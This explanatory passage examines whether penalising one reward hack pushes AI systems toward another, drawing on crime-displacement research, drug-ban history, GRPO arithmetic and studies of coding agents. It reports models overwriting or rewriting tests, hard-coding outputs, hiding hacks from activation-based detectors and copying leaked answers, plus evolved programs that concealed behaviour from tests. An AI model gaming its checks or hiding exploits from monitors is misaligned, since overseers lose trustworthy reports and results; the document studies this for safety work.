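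He hoped this would extend well beyond vases, so that an AI given enough patches on other matters might infer restrictions nobody had mentioned, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether any set of examples could be deep enough for that, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people who supply the patches.

Yudkowsky argues that a set of examples labelled as "not the kind of X we mean" is unlikely to pin down all the ways in which a plan could be bad. The set of molecules that "poisonous" covers has a very complicated shape, and people find the word simple only because they already sort molecules by what matters to them. "Low-value" is even more complex. If someone had managed to give the AI a complete concept of value, the single instruction to avoid low-value plans would make the patches unnecessary.

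Whether this defeats Armstrong's proposal depends on what the learner already knows. A learner with no concepts would need a huge number of examples, but a few vases might be enough for one that already had a good concept of breaking things. Learning also tends to favour simple rules that fit the examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a growing list of colours. But this preference can lead to the wrong rule. When people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits all the evidence and may well be simpler than what they intended.

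The learned restriction can also fail if the designers use it as a detector while the AI still maximises its reward. Suppose the detector misses only 1 harmful plan in 10,000, and the AI can find 100,000 harmful plans that would each get more reward than honest work. About ten of them will escape the penalty, and the AI needs only one. Those ten may be very different from every example the designers supplied, because they escape through a mistake in the learned rule. Armstrong's proposal is safer if learning the restriction also changes the AI's aims, so that it no longer looks for exceptions, but patches that teach an AI to recognise a rule don't necessarily change its aims.

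### Does banned behaviour among people move next door?

Yudkowsky also appeals to human behaviour. When a law bans a profitable strategy and people expect no punishment for obeying only its letter, he writes, they "very often" switch to a similar strategy that is barely legal. He admits that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same comparison with companies, for which profit is the reward. A company may hire a large team of lawyers to avoid tax legally (substitution) or break the law in ways that nobody can detect (concealment). These examples don't show how often a ban has such a result.

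Criminologists have tried to measure it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder or less rewarding in particular settings. They looked for two side effects. One was displacement, in which offenders move to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. The other was diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where the measure didn't apply. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results:

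| What might change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette and Bowers found displacement in about a quarter of the examinations, and benefits spread about as often. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved elsewhere, on average, than was prevented. An earlier review by Eck (1993) found little or no displacement in 91% of 33 studies. Guerette and Bowers conclude that displacement is the exception, which is hard to reconcile with "very often", at least for this kind of crime.

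However, geography strongly affects the overall figures. Nearly half the examinations concerned whether crime had moved to another place, and diffusion was more common than displacement only in that group. In the other 300 examinations, displacement was more common than diffusion but still in the minority, at 28% against 17%. Those examinations are closer to the case of an agent changing its method, so the comparison with AI should rest more on them than on the even split in the bottom row.

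The percentages are shares of the examinations, so they don't mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes reappeared elsewhere. Two reviewers coded each case for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing treats the results as a general guide only. Some displacement probably went unrecorded, because offenders may have moved to another police district or switched to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Developers have the same problem when an agent moves to an exploit that their detector doesn't cover.

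Criminological evidence supports Yudkowsky more on resemblance than on whether a substitute appears at all. Most examinations found no substitute, but according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, crime that does move tends to stay close to its original location and to involve similar targets and tactics. Criminologists explain this by familiarity. Offenders know certain streets and methods, and anything else takes more effort and carries more risk, so their search for a substitute starts with what they already know.

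### A banned drug and its relatives

Synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that act on the same receptors in the body as cannabis, are an example of a close substitute. One of the first was JWH-018, which sellers put into herbal mixtures known as "Spice". *Synthetic cannabinoid JWH-073 alters both acute behavior and in vivo/vitro electrophysiological responses* reports that JWH-073 came onto the illegal market after a 2008 ban on JWH-018. The new drug had similar effects at roughly half the potency. *The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* gives the full chemical names as 1-pentyl-3-(1-naphthoyl)indole for JWH-018 and 1-butyl-3-(1-naphthoyl)indole for JWH-073. The two molecules differ only in the length of one chain, which has five carbon atoms in JWH-018 (pentyl) and four in JWH-073 (butyl).

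Both reasons for resemblance apply here. The two drugs act on the same receptors, so they produce the effect customers pay for in the same way, and removing one carbon atom from a known molecule is a small change for a chemist to make. *“Spice”-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that at least eight structurally similar substances had appeared on the German market within about three years of the first discoveries. Germany and other countries responded by banning whole groups of related chemicals.

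*Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues, 2022) studied the 2016 German law that banned whole groups of substances, using interviews with 193 drug users, addiction workers and law-enforcement officials. New substances had emerged that circumvented the ban. Some users said that they or others had cut down, while others described a move to more dangerous habits. Interviews like these can show that displacement occurred, but not how much of the original drug use it replaced.

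Ireland went further in 2010 with a law that defines the banned substances by their effect on the mind, which the variants share. Kühnl and colleagues recount that one study found sellers there still switched to substances the law didn't control, while others found that disorders from using these drugs and drug-related psychiatric admissions declined after the law. The decline may have had other causes, but one would expect it if a broader ban left fewer good substitutes. Critics of such laws object that "psychoactive" is very hard to define legally, much as Yudkowsky would predict from the example of "poisonous".

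*Psychotomimetic symptoms after a moderate dose of a synthetic cannabinoid (JWH-018)* notes that use of JWH-018 never completely vanished after the bans, although more potent compounds, many of them structurally similar, replaced it. JWH-073 was weaker than the drug it replaced, so a structurally similar replacement can be either more or less harmful than the original.

### How far people resemble the agents in the argument

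Drug makers and thieves respond to bans differently, partly because their motives differ. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects displacement mainly from career criminals, addicts and people who offend for money, because they have strong reasons to learn a new method, while opportunists more often give up. After street closures and intensive policing at a street prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they left when it became harder. An agent that maximises one quantity is persistent, like a career criminal.

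People also misjudge where a ban ends. Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* attributes the spread of benefits beyond a measure's targets partly to offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, burglaries fell across the whole estate, although only some houses had extra protection. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing suggests that offenders often believe such measures cover more than they do. The AI in Yudkowsky's story does not make this mistake, since each new plan falls just outside the latest penalty.

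Producers of synthetic drugs are a closer comparison than burglars, because they can read the exact wording of the law and employ chemists to work around it. A coding agent in training has no such text and learns where a penalty applies only from the rewards for what it has tried, so it may at first avoid harmless actions that resemble the penalised one. But a failed attempt sets the agent back far less than an arrest sets back a burglar, and training includes a great many attempts.

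## How training shifts an agent to another exploit

A coding agent in training learns from the programs it happens to write, not from a list of strategies and their rewards. What it does after a penalty therefore depends on which other strategies it tries.

### One training step

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores a model's attempts against each other. In each step the model produces several rollouts for the same problem, and each rollout gets an advantage:

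advantage = reward of the rollout − average reward of the group

The training program then adjusts the model to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. The adjustment is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

This is the simplified form of GRPO proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues drop the first division because it gives extra weight to very easy or very hard problems, and the second because it encourages long wrong answers.

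Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coding agent writes eight programs for one problem. One solves it honestly, two are honest attempts that fail, four overwrite the tests and one hard-codes the outputs. A program earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so the average reward is 0.75. The company then changes the reward for overwriting to −1, and the average for the same eight programs falls to −0.25.

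| Programs | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 honest success | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +1.25 |
| 2 honest failures | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 4 that overwrite the tests | 1 | +0.25 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 that hard-codes outputs | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +1.25 |

The penalty makes the push towards hard-coding five times as strong, although the reward for hard-coding hasn't changed. It lowers the reward of half the group by 2, so the group's average reward falls by 1 and the advantage of each unpenalised program rises by 1. In general, if a penalty lowers the reward of a fraction q of the group by Δ, the advantage of each unpenalised rollout rises by qΔ.

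The honest success gets the same boost as the hard-coded program, because both earned the same reward and the calculation uses nothing else about them. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, would raise both advantages to about +1.5 and leave them equal.

Even the two failed programs have a positive advantage, because failing earns a higher reward than being caught. This boost lasts only while the agent still overwrites tests. Suppose a later group contains no overwriting, just two honest successes, four honest failures and two hard-coded programs. The average reward is 0.5, so each success and each hard-coded program has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has −0.5. The advantages of the six honest attempts add up to −1, down from +1.75 in the step just after the penalty, while those of the two hard-coded programs add up to +1. If training affects honest attempts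 as a group, honest work may therefore become more common at first and then give way to hard-coding, even though the company has not changed the reward again.

Concealment can spread in the same way. Suppose the detector misses one of the four programs that overwrite the tests. The average reward is then 0. The missed program, the honest success and the hard-coded program each have an advantage of +1, and the three caught programs each have −1. Training reinforces whatever distinguishes the missed program from the three caught ones, whether or not the agent was trying to hide anything.

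### Exploits the agent never tries

An exploit that appears in no group has no advantage, so training can't reinforce it. Liu and colleagues note that a model that can't produce even one correct answer likewise has no reward signal to learn from. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with automatically checked rewards. Within the number of attempts allowed, more problems had a verified solution only before training than only after it. These results concern correct solutions, not exploits, but they suggest that this kind of training mostly makes existing strategies more reliable.

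However, a rare exploit has many chances to appear. In the training runs that Wu and Tang (2026) describe in *From Rebound to Remedy*, a model writes 256 programs in each of 200 steps, or 51,200 in all. If an exploit's frequency stayed constant at 1 in 2,000 programs, it would appear about 26 times. At 1 in a million, it would have only a 5% chance of appearing at all.

An untried exploit can also gain some of the probability that a penalised program loses, but as in the earlier worked examples, common alternatives gain the most, and an exploit the model almost never uses gains almost nothing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) both derived a similar result for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at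 a time.

Zhu and colleagues also found that penalties alone can teach good behaviour. They trained models on maths problems by making wrong answers less likely, without ever reinforcing correct ones. One model then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after ordinary GRPO. But their penalty applied to every wrong answer, so it never favoured one kind of wrong answer over a correct one. The coding company penalises only one kind of bad program, so hard-coding is among the behaviours that become more likely.

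### The exploit it tries most often

When two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one still gets more reinforcement because it appears in more rollouts, and each one reinforces it. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when a model can reach several correct solutions to a maths problem, training tends to reinforce the one that was already most probable. In KL-regularised training, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded strategies in their original ratio, but a real training run may not reach that policy.

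In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against a language-model judge that sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a single curly bracket. They predicted exploits from each worthless pattern's exposure, which is how often the model produced it before training multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. To test whether exposure causes exploitation, they added the patterns to earlier training data in different amounts.

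The model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. A weakness in the judge mattered little if the model rarely produced the answer that would exploit it.

In four runs, a rule masked one of the patterns, which resembles patching a known exploit. Lyu and colleagues had recorded predictions before training, and these held in three of the four runs. Four runs are few, and predictions of which exploit comes first are little guide to how much misbehaviour there will be. Developers could still do the same before adding a penalty, by sampling the agent's current programs and checking which other exploits already appear and pass. Deng and colleagues take a similar measurement to predict when hacking will begin, using 1,024 samples per problem for overwriting tests and 256 for hard-coding.

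An exploit may be common from the start for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad demonstrations before reinforcement learning can seed one. Earlier exploitation can have a similar effect. An agent that has overwritten tests for many steps has probably learnt several ways to do it, and these will be among the alternatives it samples most. This is a concrete case of the small-steps argument that a replacement may resemble the banned action. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* describes something similar in simulations that repeatedly patched loopholes over 100 iterations. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, the model adapted to the wording of the patches but kept the underlying exploit.

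### When honest work rarely pays

The group of eight contained one honest success. On a harder problem, all three honest attempts might have failed, leaving the hard-coded program as the only one to pass, with an advantage of +1.375 after the penalty. If all three had succeeded on an easier problem, they and the hard-coded program would each have had an advantage of +1, so training would have reinforced honest work three times as much as hard-coding.

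Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard prompts, where few programs pass and an accepted exploit scores well above its group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards increases this difference. If only one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6. If six pass, each has an advantage of about 0.6.

Wu and Tang studied the effect of difficulty in more detail. They gave two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The models never saw the tests, but they could rewrite the function that ran them, although no prompt suggested it. Both models went through three phases, in all five repetitions with different random seeds:

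- In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements, which always pass.

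Wu and Tang call the return to hacking a "rebound". The earlier retreat happened because the first kind of rewriting didn't work, not because of a penalty. So the rebound isn't an example of displacement by a penalty, but it shows what can happen when one version of an exploit stops earning reward and honest work also earns little.

They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained the models on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Second, they capped the number of correct programs that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

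Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase also helped the models understand what a passing program looks like. A simpler possible explanation is that a model happened to produce a rewrite that always passed, and training quickly amplified it because it earned 3.5 in a group where most programs earned 0.5 or less.

### Harder tasks and hardened environments

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked at difficulty in finished models. The benchmark gives an agent multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, and records shortcuts such as reading leaked answers, skipping steps or changing the grading code. Each task has a standard and a hard version. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls (such as running a command) on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones. All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks, including these five:

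| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The small increases for models that started near zero could each be chance, but the pattern across all 13 is clear. The hard versions also have more data, tighter time limits and more decoys, so the extra honest work alone may not have caused the rise. Thaman did no training, so the results can't show training replacing one exploit with another. They do suggest that an agent facing harder problems will try exploits more often, which gives training more of them to reinforce.

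DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and their initial training on text. R1-Zero then went through reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. R1-Zero's much higher exploit rate fits the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies exploits, but the models' training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also measured how often agents used exploits in a hardened version of the environment. Four hardening measures together lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one task, o3 had found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two tool calls, where an honest solution takes about eight. When Thaman removed the directory containing the file, o3 solved the task honestly.

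Applied separately, the measures did much less:

| Measure | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Restricted access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter, protected grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each measure had removed its share independently, the combination would have left about 1.3%. The observed 0.8% is lower, which would make sense if some agents switched to another route when only one was closed. But the difference is small, and the measures may have reinforced each other in some other way. Every measure reduced the total, so none led to full substitution. Agents trained in the hardened environment might have behaved differently, because they would have had many attempts to find the remaining exploits.

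### Why Wu and Tang's penalty only subtracts

Wu and Tang also tried to stop the hacking with a penalty based on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They took 60 pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other a proper solution, and calculated the average difference in activations to get a "shortcut direction". They scored each rollout by how far its activations pointed in this direction. When the model had access to the tests during training, the average score rose along with the rate of hacking.

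The penalty uses z, the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. One version subtracts an amount:

new reward = reward − 2 × max(z, 0)

The max makes the penalty one-sided, so a rollout with a below-average shortcut score keeps its reward unchanged. Without the max, a rollout one standard deviation below the average would receive a bonus of 2 points, two-thirds of what it could earn by passing the tests. The model could then earn reward by lowering its shortcut score instead of solving problems, a new exploit created by the penalty. Even with the max, a hack that scores below average keeps its full reward, so the model can still gain by hiding hacks from the detector.

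The other version multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as z rises. Wu and Tang compared both with a penalty from a language-model judge that looked for signs of hacking. The table gives the share of test problems on which each model hacked when it could, and the share it solved when it couldn't:

| Training | Phi: hacked | Phi: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
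| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Subtracting penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplying penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

A calculation with their formulas suggests why multiplying worked better than subtracting. For a successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and a shortcut score one standard deviation above the average, subtraction lowers the reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Multiplication lowers it to about −1.6. When honest successes are rare, most honest programs in a group fail, so a hack that still scores higher than a failure will often have a positive advantage.

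These penalties reduced hacking and restored some of the lost ability to solve problems. But the models couldn't see the tests, so they had no outputs to hard-code and little opportunity to switch to another exploit. Blocking access to the tests worked best. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler, and say they left access open to study hacking.

### What the model can do

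A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one can't. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early demonstration in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, training agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. Five of the proxies lowered the true reward, and for four of those the behaviour changed abruptly as the agents grew larger. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, small agents let cars merge onto a highway. Larger agents stopped the merging cars completely, which kept the rest of the traffic fast.

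Later studies of language models have found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked in 8% of cases and models with 7 to 8 billion in 45–50%. But *SpecBench* found that stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out test scores, although even the strongest had a gap. Rogero reviews several such comparisons and calls the results on frequency mixed, but finds that more capable models' hacks are more sophisticated.

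One possible reason for the disagreement is that a more capable agent finds both more honest solutions and more exploits during training. Which increase is larger will depend on the tasks. A stronger agent may stop hard-coding answers to problems it can now solve, but still find a new exploit for problems it can't.

A model may also be able to use an exploit without being inclined to try it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tried to produce exploits through reinforcement learning. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, wrote a flawed checker for each kind, and trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many ways. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the checkers had missed.

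The group then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When a prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find new ones, at about 35% each. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI's results bear only indirectly on displacement, because it didn't penalise an exploit and watch for a replacement. They are still evidence against the idea that a model will switch as soon as another exploit is available. A penalty on one exploit might have left Qwen 3 with few others it was inclined to try. But a model's inclinations can change with its training and task. Rogero reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain GitHub actions, their coding agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

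## What followed repairs in the catalogues of specification gaming

Researchers have collected dozens of real cases in which a learning or search system earned a high score in an unwanted way. Most accounts end with the discovery of the exploit. The few that also describe how researchers repaired the problem and what the system did next are relevant to displacement.

### Three collections

Victoria Krakovna started a public list of specification gaming examples in 2018, two years before she and her colleagues published their account of the problem. She merged several earlier lists into one of about 30 cases and invited readers to submit more through an online form. She checks that each case fits the definition. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from 2024, gives each case a title, a short description and its original source. Its entries include a simulated bicycle that circled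 its goal and a robot that made pancakes and threw them as high as it could.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures on computers. In digital evolution, a computer keeps a population of candidates and makes randomly changed copies, usually of those that score best on a fitness function, which serves as the proxy reward. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Contributors of the published stories became co-authors, so the accounts are first-hand.

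Dharna and colleagues extended the project to the rest of machine learning. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and 10 come from the public record, such as interviews and blog posts. They asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also approached researchers who had already told them a good story, for instance over drinks at a conference.

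The two papers contain 58 anecdotes, some of which include more than one story. In 14 stories, researchers repaired something and the account gives at least some idea of what happened next. Four of these repairs led to, or at least preceded, another exploit. Nine reportedly worked, with no further exploit mentioned. In the remaining story, the order of events is unclear. Krakovna's list adds a fifth case of an exploit following a repair, which involves a program called Eurisko.

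### Digital organisms that passed a test

The best-documented case of what followed a repair comes from Charles Ofria, who studied how digital organisms, short computer programs that copied themselves, cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain computational tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations instead, so he tried to stop replication rates from improving.

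Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise again.

Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test measured no improvement and they survived. In the main environment they replicated faster than before.

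He then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the main one. Lehman and colleagues report that this helped but didn't stop the improvement. The organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart, but they began performing the tasks only some of the time. An organism that skipped its tasks during the test could survive and perform them later.

A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p each time it runs. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and benefits in a later run with probability p, so it does both with probability p(1 − p). This probability is zero if the mutant always or never performs the task, and highest, at 25%, when p is one half.

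Ofria's final repair replaced the separate test with tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment. He removed any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked, probably because he was now measuring the replication he cared about in the environment where it happened.

Both earlier failures were cases of concealment, though the organisms didn't need to understand the test. The system deleted every mutant that showed an improvement in the test, so any faster mutants that remained were ones the test had missed. Ofria noticed only because he also watched replication rates in the main population.

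### Eurisko and the tournament rules

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko searched for new ideas using heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try. In the early 1980s Lenat used it to design fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a naval wargame tournament in which entrants spent an imaginary trillion credits on ships. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, Eurisko won two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules. Lenat described how the organisers changed the rules between the two wins, which the entry doesn't mention.

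The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle, in ships that carried fuel. One of Eurisko's heuristics led it to use warships for this. When a front-line ship suffered moderate damage, it traded places with an undamaged warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed this, but other players had done it only in desperation, near the end of a battle.

The organisers thought the design too powerful, so from 1982 they made trading places slower. In Lenat's view, the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't make the whole fleet less agile.

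Both the self-sinking ship and the earlier trick keep damaged ships from weakening the fleet. But if Lenat was right about the loopholes, the rule change, unlike the coding agent's penalty, also made some other strategies more rewarding.

Whether Eurisko misbehaved is debatable. A competitor is supposed to win within the rules, so an unfamiliar winning design might count as good play. The case fits the definition of an exploit only if the true objective was the kind of contest the organisers had in mind.

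### Jumping creatures, carbon atoms and hide-and-seek

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But occasionally evolution produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high to begin with.

Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started out lowest. A motionless tower would now score almost nothing. In the next experiments, some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, and they were again extremely tall. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot high into the air.

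This repair changed the reward itself, but the new reward still favoured a tall body because a longer pole could lift the foot higher. The new exploit therefore resembled the old one, as expected from Yudkowsky's argument when both earn their reward in a similar way. Lehman and colleagues don't describe a further repair.

William Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new structure like the buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms supplied the fitness score. Evolution reached a very low energy by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

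In the fourth case, OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The world originally had no edge, and the hiders, who had a head start, learned to pick up a wall and run away indefinitely, hidden behind it. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers enclosed the play area and penalised agents for leaving it.

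Both teams then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. The hiders barricaded themselves in, and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because agents could move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

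These exploits came after the repair, but it may not have caused them. According to the researchers' description in *Specification Gaming Examples*, hiders learned to run away endlessly only "in rare cases". If so, most training runs would probably have reached the later exploits without the repair. The ramp trick is more closely connected to the repair, because the hiders needed an outer wall to push the ramps through.

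| Case | Patch | Kind of patch | What came next | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms | Deletion of mutants that replicate faster in a test | Ban enforced by a detector | No replication during the test | Concealment |
| Ofria's organisms | Random test inputs | Better detector for the same ban | Tasks performed only some of the time | Concealment |
| Eurisko | Slower trading of places | Lower payoff for one act | A ship that sinks itself | Substitution |
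| Krcah's jumpers | Score based on the lowest block | New reward | Somersaulting poles | Substitution |
| Punch's carbon | No atoms at the same point | Ban on one arrangement | Violation of another physical law | Substitution |
| Hide-and-seek | Outer walls and a penalty for leaving | Block and penalty | Ramps forced through walls, box surfing | Substitution, if the repair caused it |

Concealment appears only in Ofria's experiment, where a detector decided which organisms survived. Substitution followed both bans and changes to the reward. Krcah's new score removed the reward for a motionless tower, just as the outer walls removed the benefit of running away, but in each case another unwanted behaviour still brought a reward.

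The case with an unclear order comes from StarCraft II, a computer game in which researchers trained agents to control an army. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents let these shields recover so that they could damage the units again instead of destroying them. In another exploit, the agents left the area in which the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's own fairly competent program took over and fought for them.

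Dharna and colleagues present the second exploit as following the repair of the first. But Jakob Foerster, who sent them the account of the second exploit, places it in the first experiments, before the researchers added rewards for intermediate progress. The first exploit, involving the shield, depended on such rewards, so it may have come after the second.

### Restrictions that were there from the start

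In some other cases, a system got round a restriction that wasn't a response to an earlier exploit. One owner connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded speed while discouraging contact with the bumper sensors. *Specification Gaming Examples* recounts that the robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. This is the plainest example in the catalogues of an agent avoiding a penalty without avoiding the behaviour the penalty was meant to discourage. But the source is a single tweet, and nobody reports how often the robot would have hit things without the penalty.

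In another experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box. They then disabled the gripper so it could no longer open and close, and expected the arm to do little more than push the box around. The algorithm found a way to force the gripper's fingers open by striking the box, and the arm picked the box up. Grasping the box wasn't misbehaviour, but the researchers had blocked only one way of opening the gripper.

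### Repairs that worked

Kai Olav Ellefsen and two colleagues evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were safe in every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answers into the networks. But some networks scored well while ignoring nearly all of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. The researchers removed this second shortcut by randomising the order, and networks could then score well only by learning about the objects.

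Several other successful repairs also removed the exploit's advantage. Karl Sims evolved creatures that swam at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts, which built up errors in the simulated physics. Others launched themselves into the air by knocking two corners of their bodies together. After Sims corrected the physics, the creatures eventually evolved to move realistically. In the video game NERO, evolving robots learned a wiggle that let them walk up walls. The developers fixed the bug, and the robots walked around the walls as intended.

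Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in the game *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. He then raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that another repair, letting the agent detect flowers without seeing their exact shape and colour, might only have led it to other sources of novelty.

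A ban worked in one case. A reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists feared it would break. The researchers removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it controlled the plasma without them. They could list every unwanted option, and the remaining coils were enough to earn the reward.

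A better evaluator also helped in one case. People were judging from a video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Ofria's improved test also helped, but the organisms in his experiment could still pass it by chance.

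GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, passed a test for sorted output by always returning an empty list. In another case it deleted the files that held the correct answers, and when researchers limited its use of the processor, it produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour "eventually" led to properly repaired programs, but they don't say how many attempts this took. The last two successes involved language models, and researchers achieved them by changing what they showed a judge or how it compared answers.

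### Why the stories give no rate

Leaving out StarCraft, the two papers contain four sequels and nine repairs that apparently worked. These counts can't be used to estimate how often displacement occurs, because nobody knows how many repairs researchers made in all the projects the stories come from. Sequels probably also look more common than they are, because both papers draw on requests for surprising stories and a repair that works at once is less surprising.

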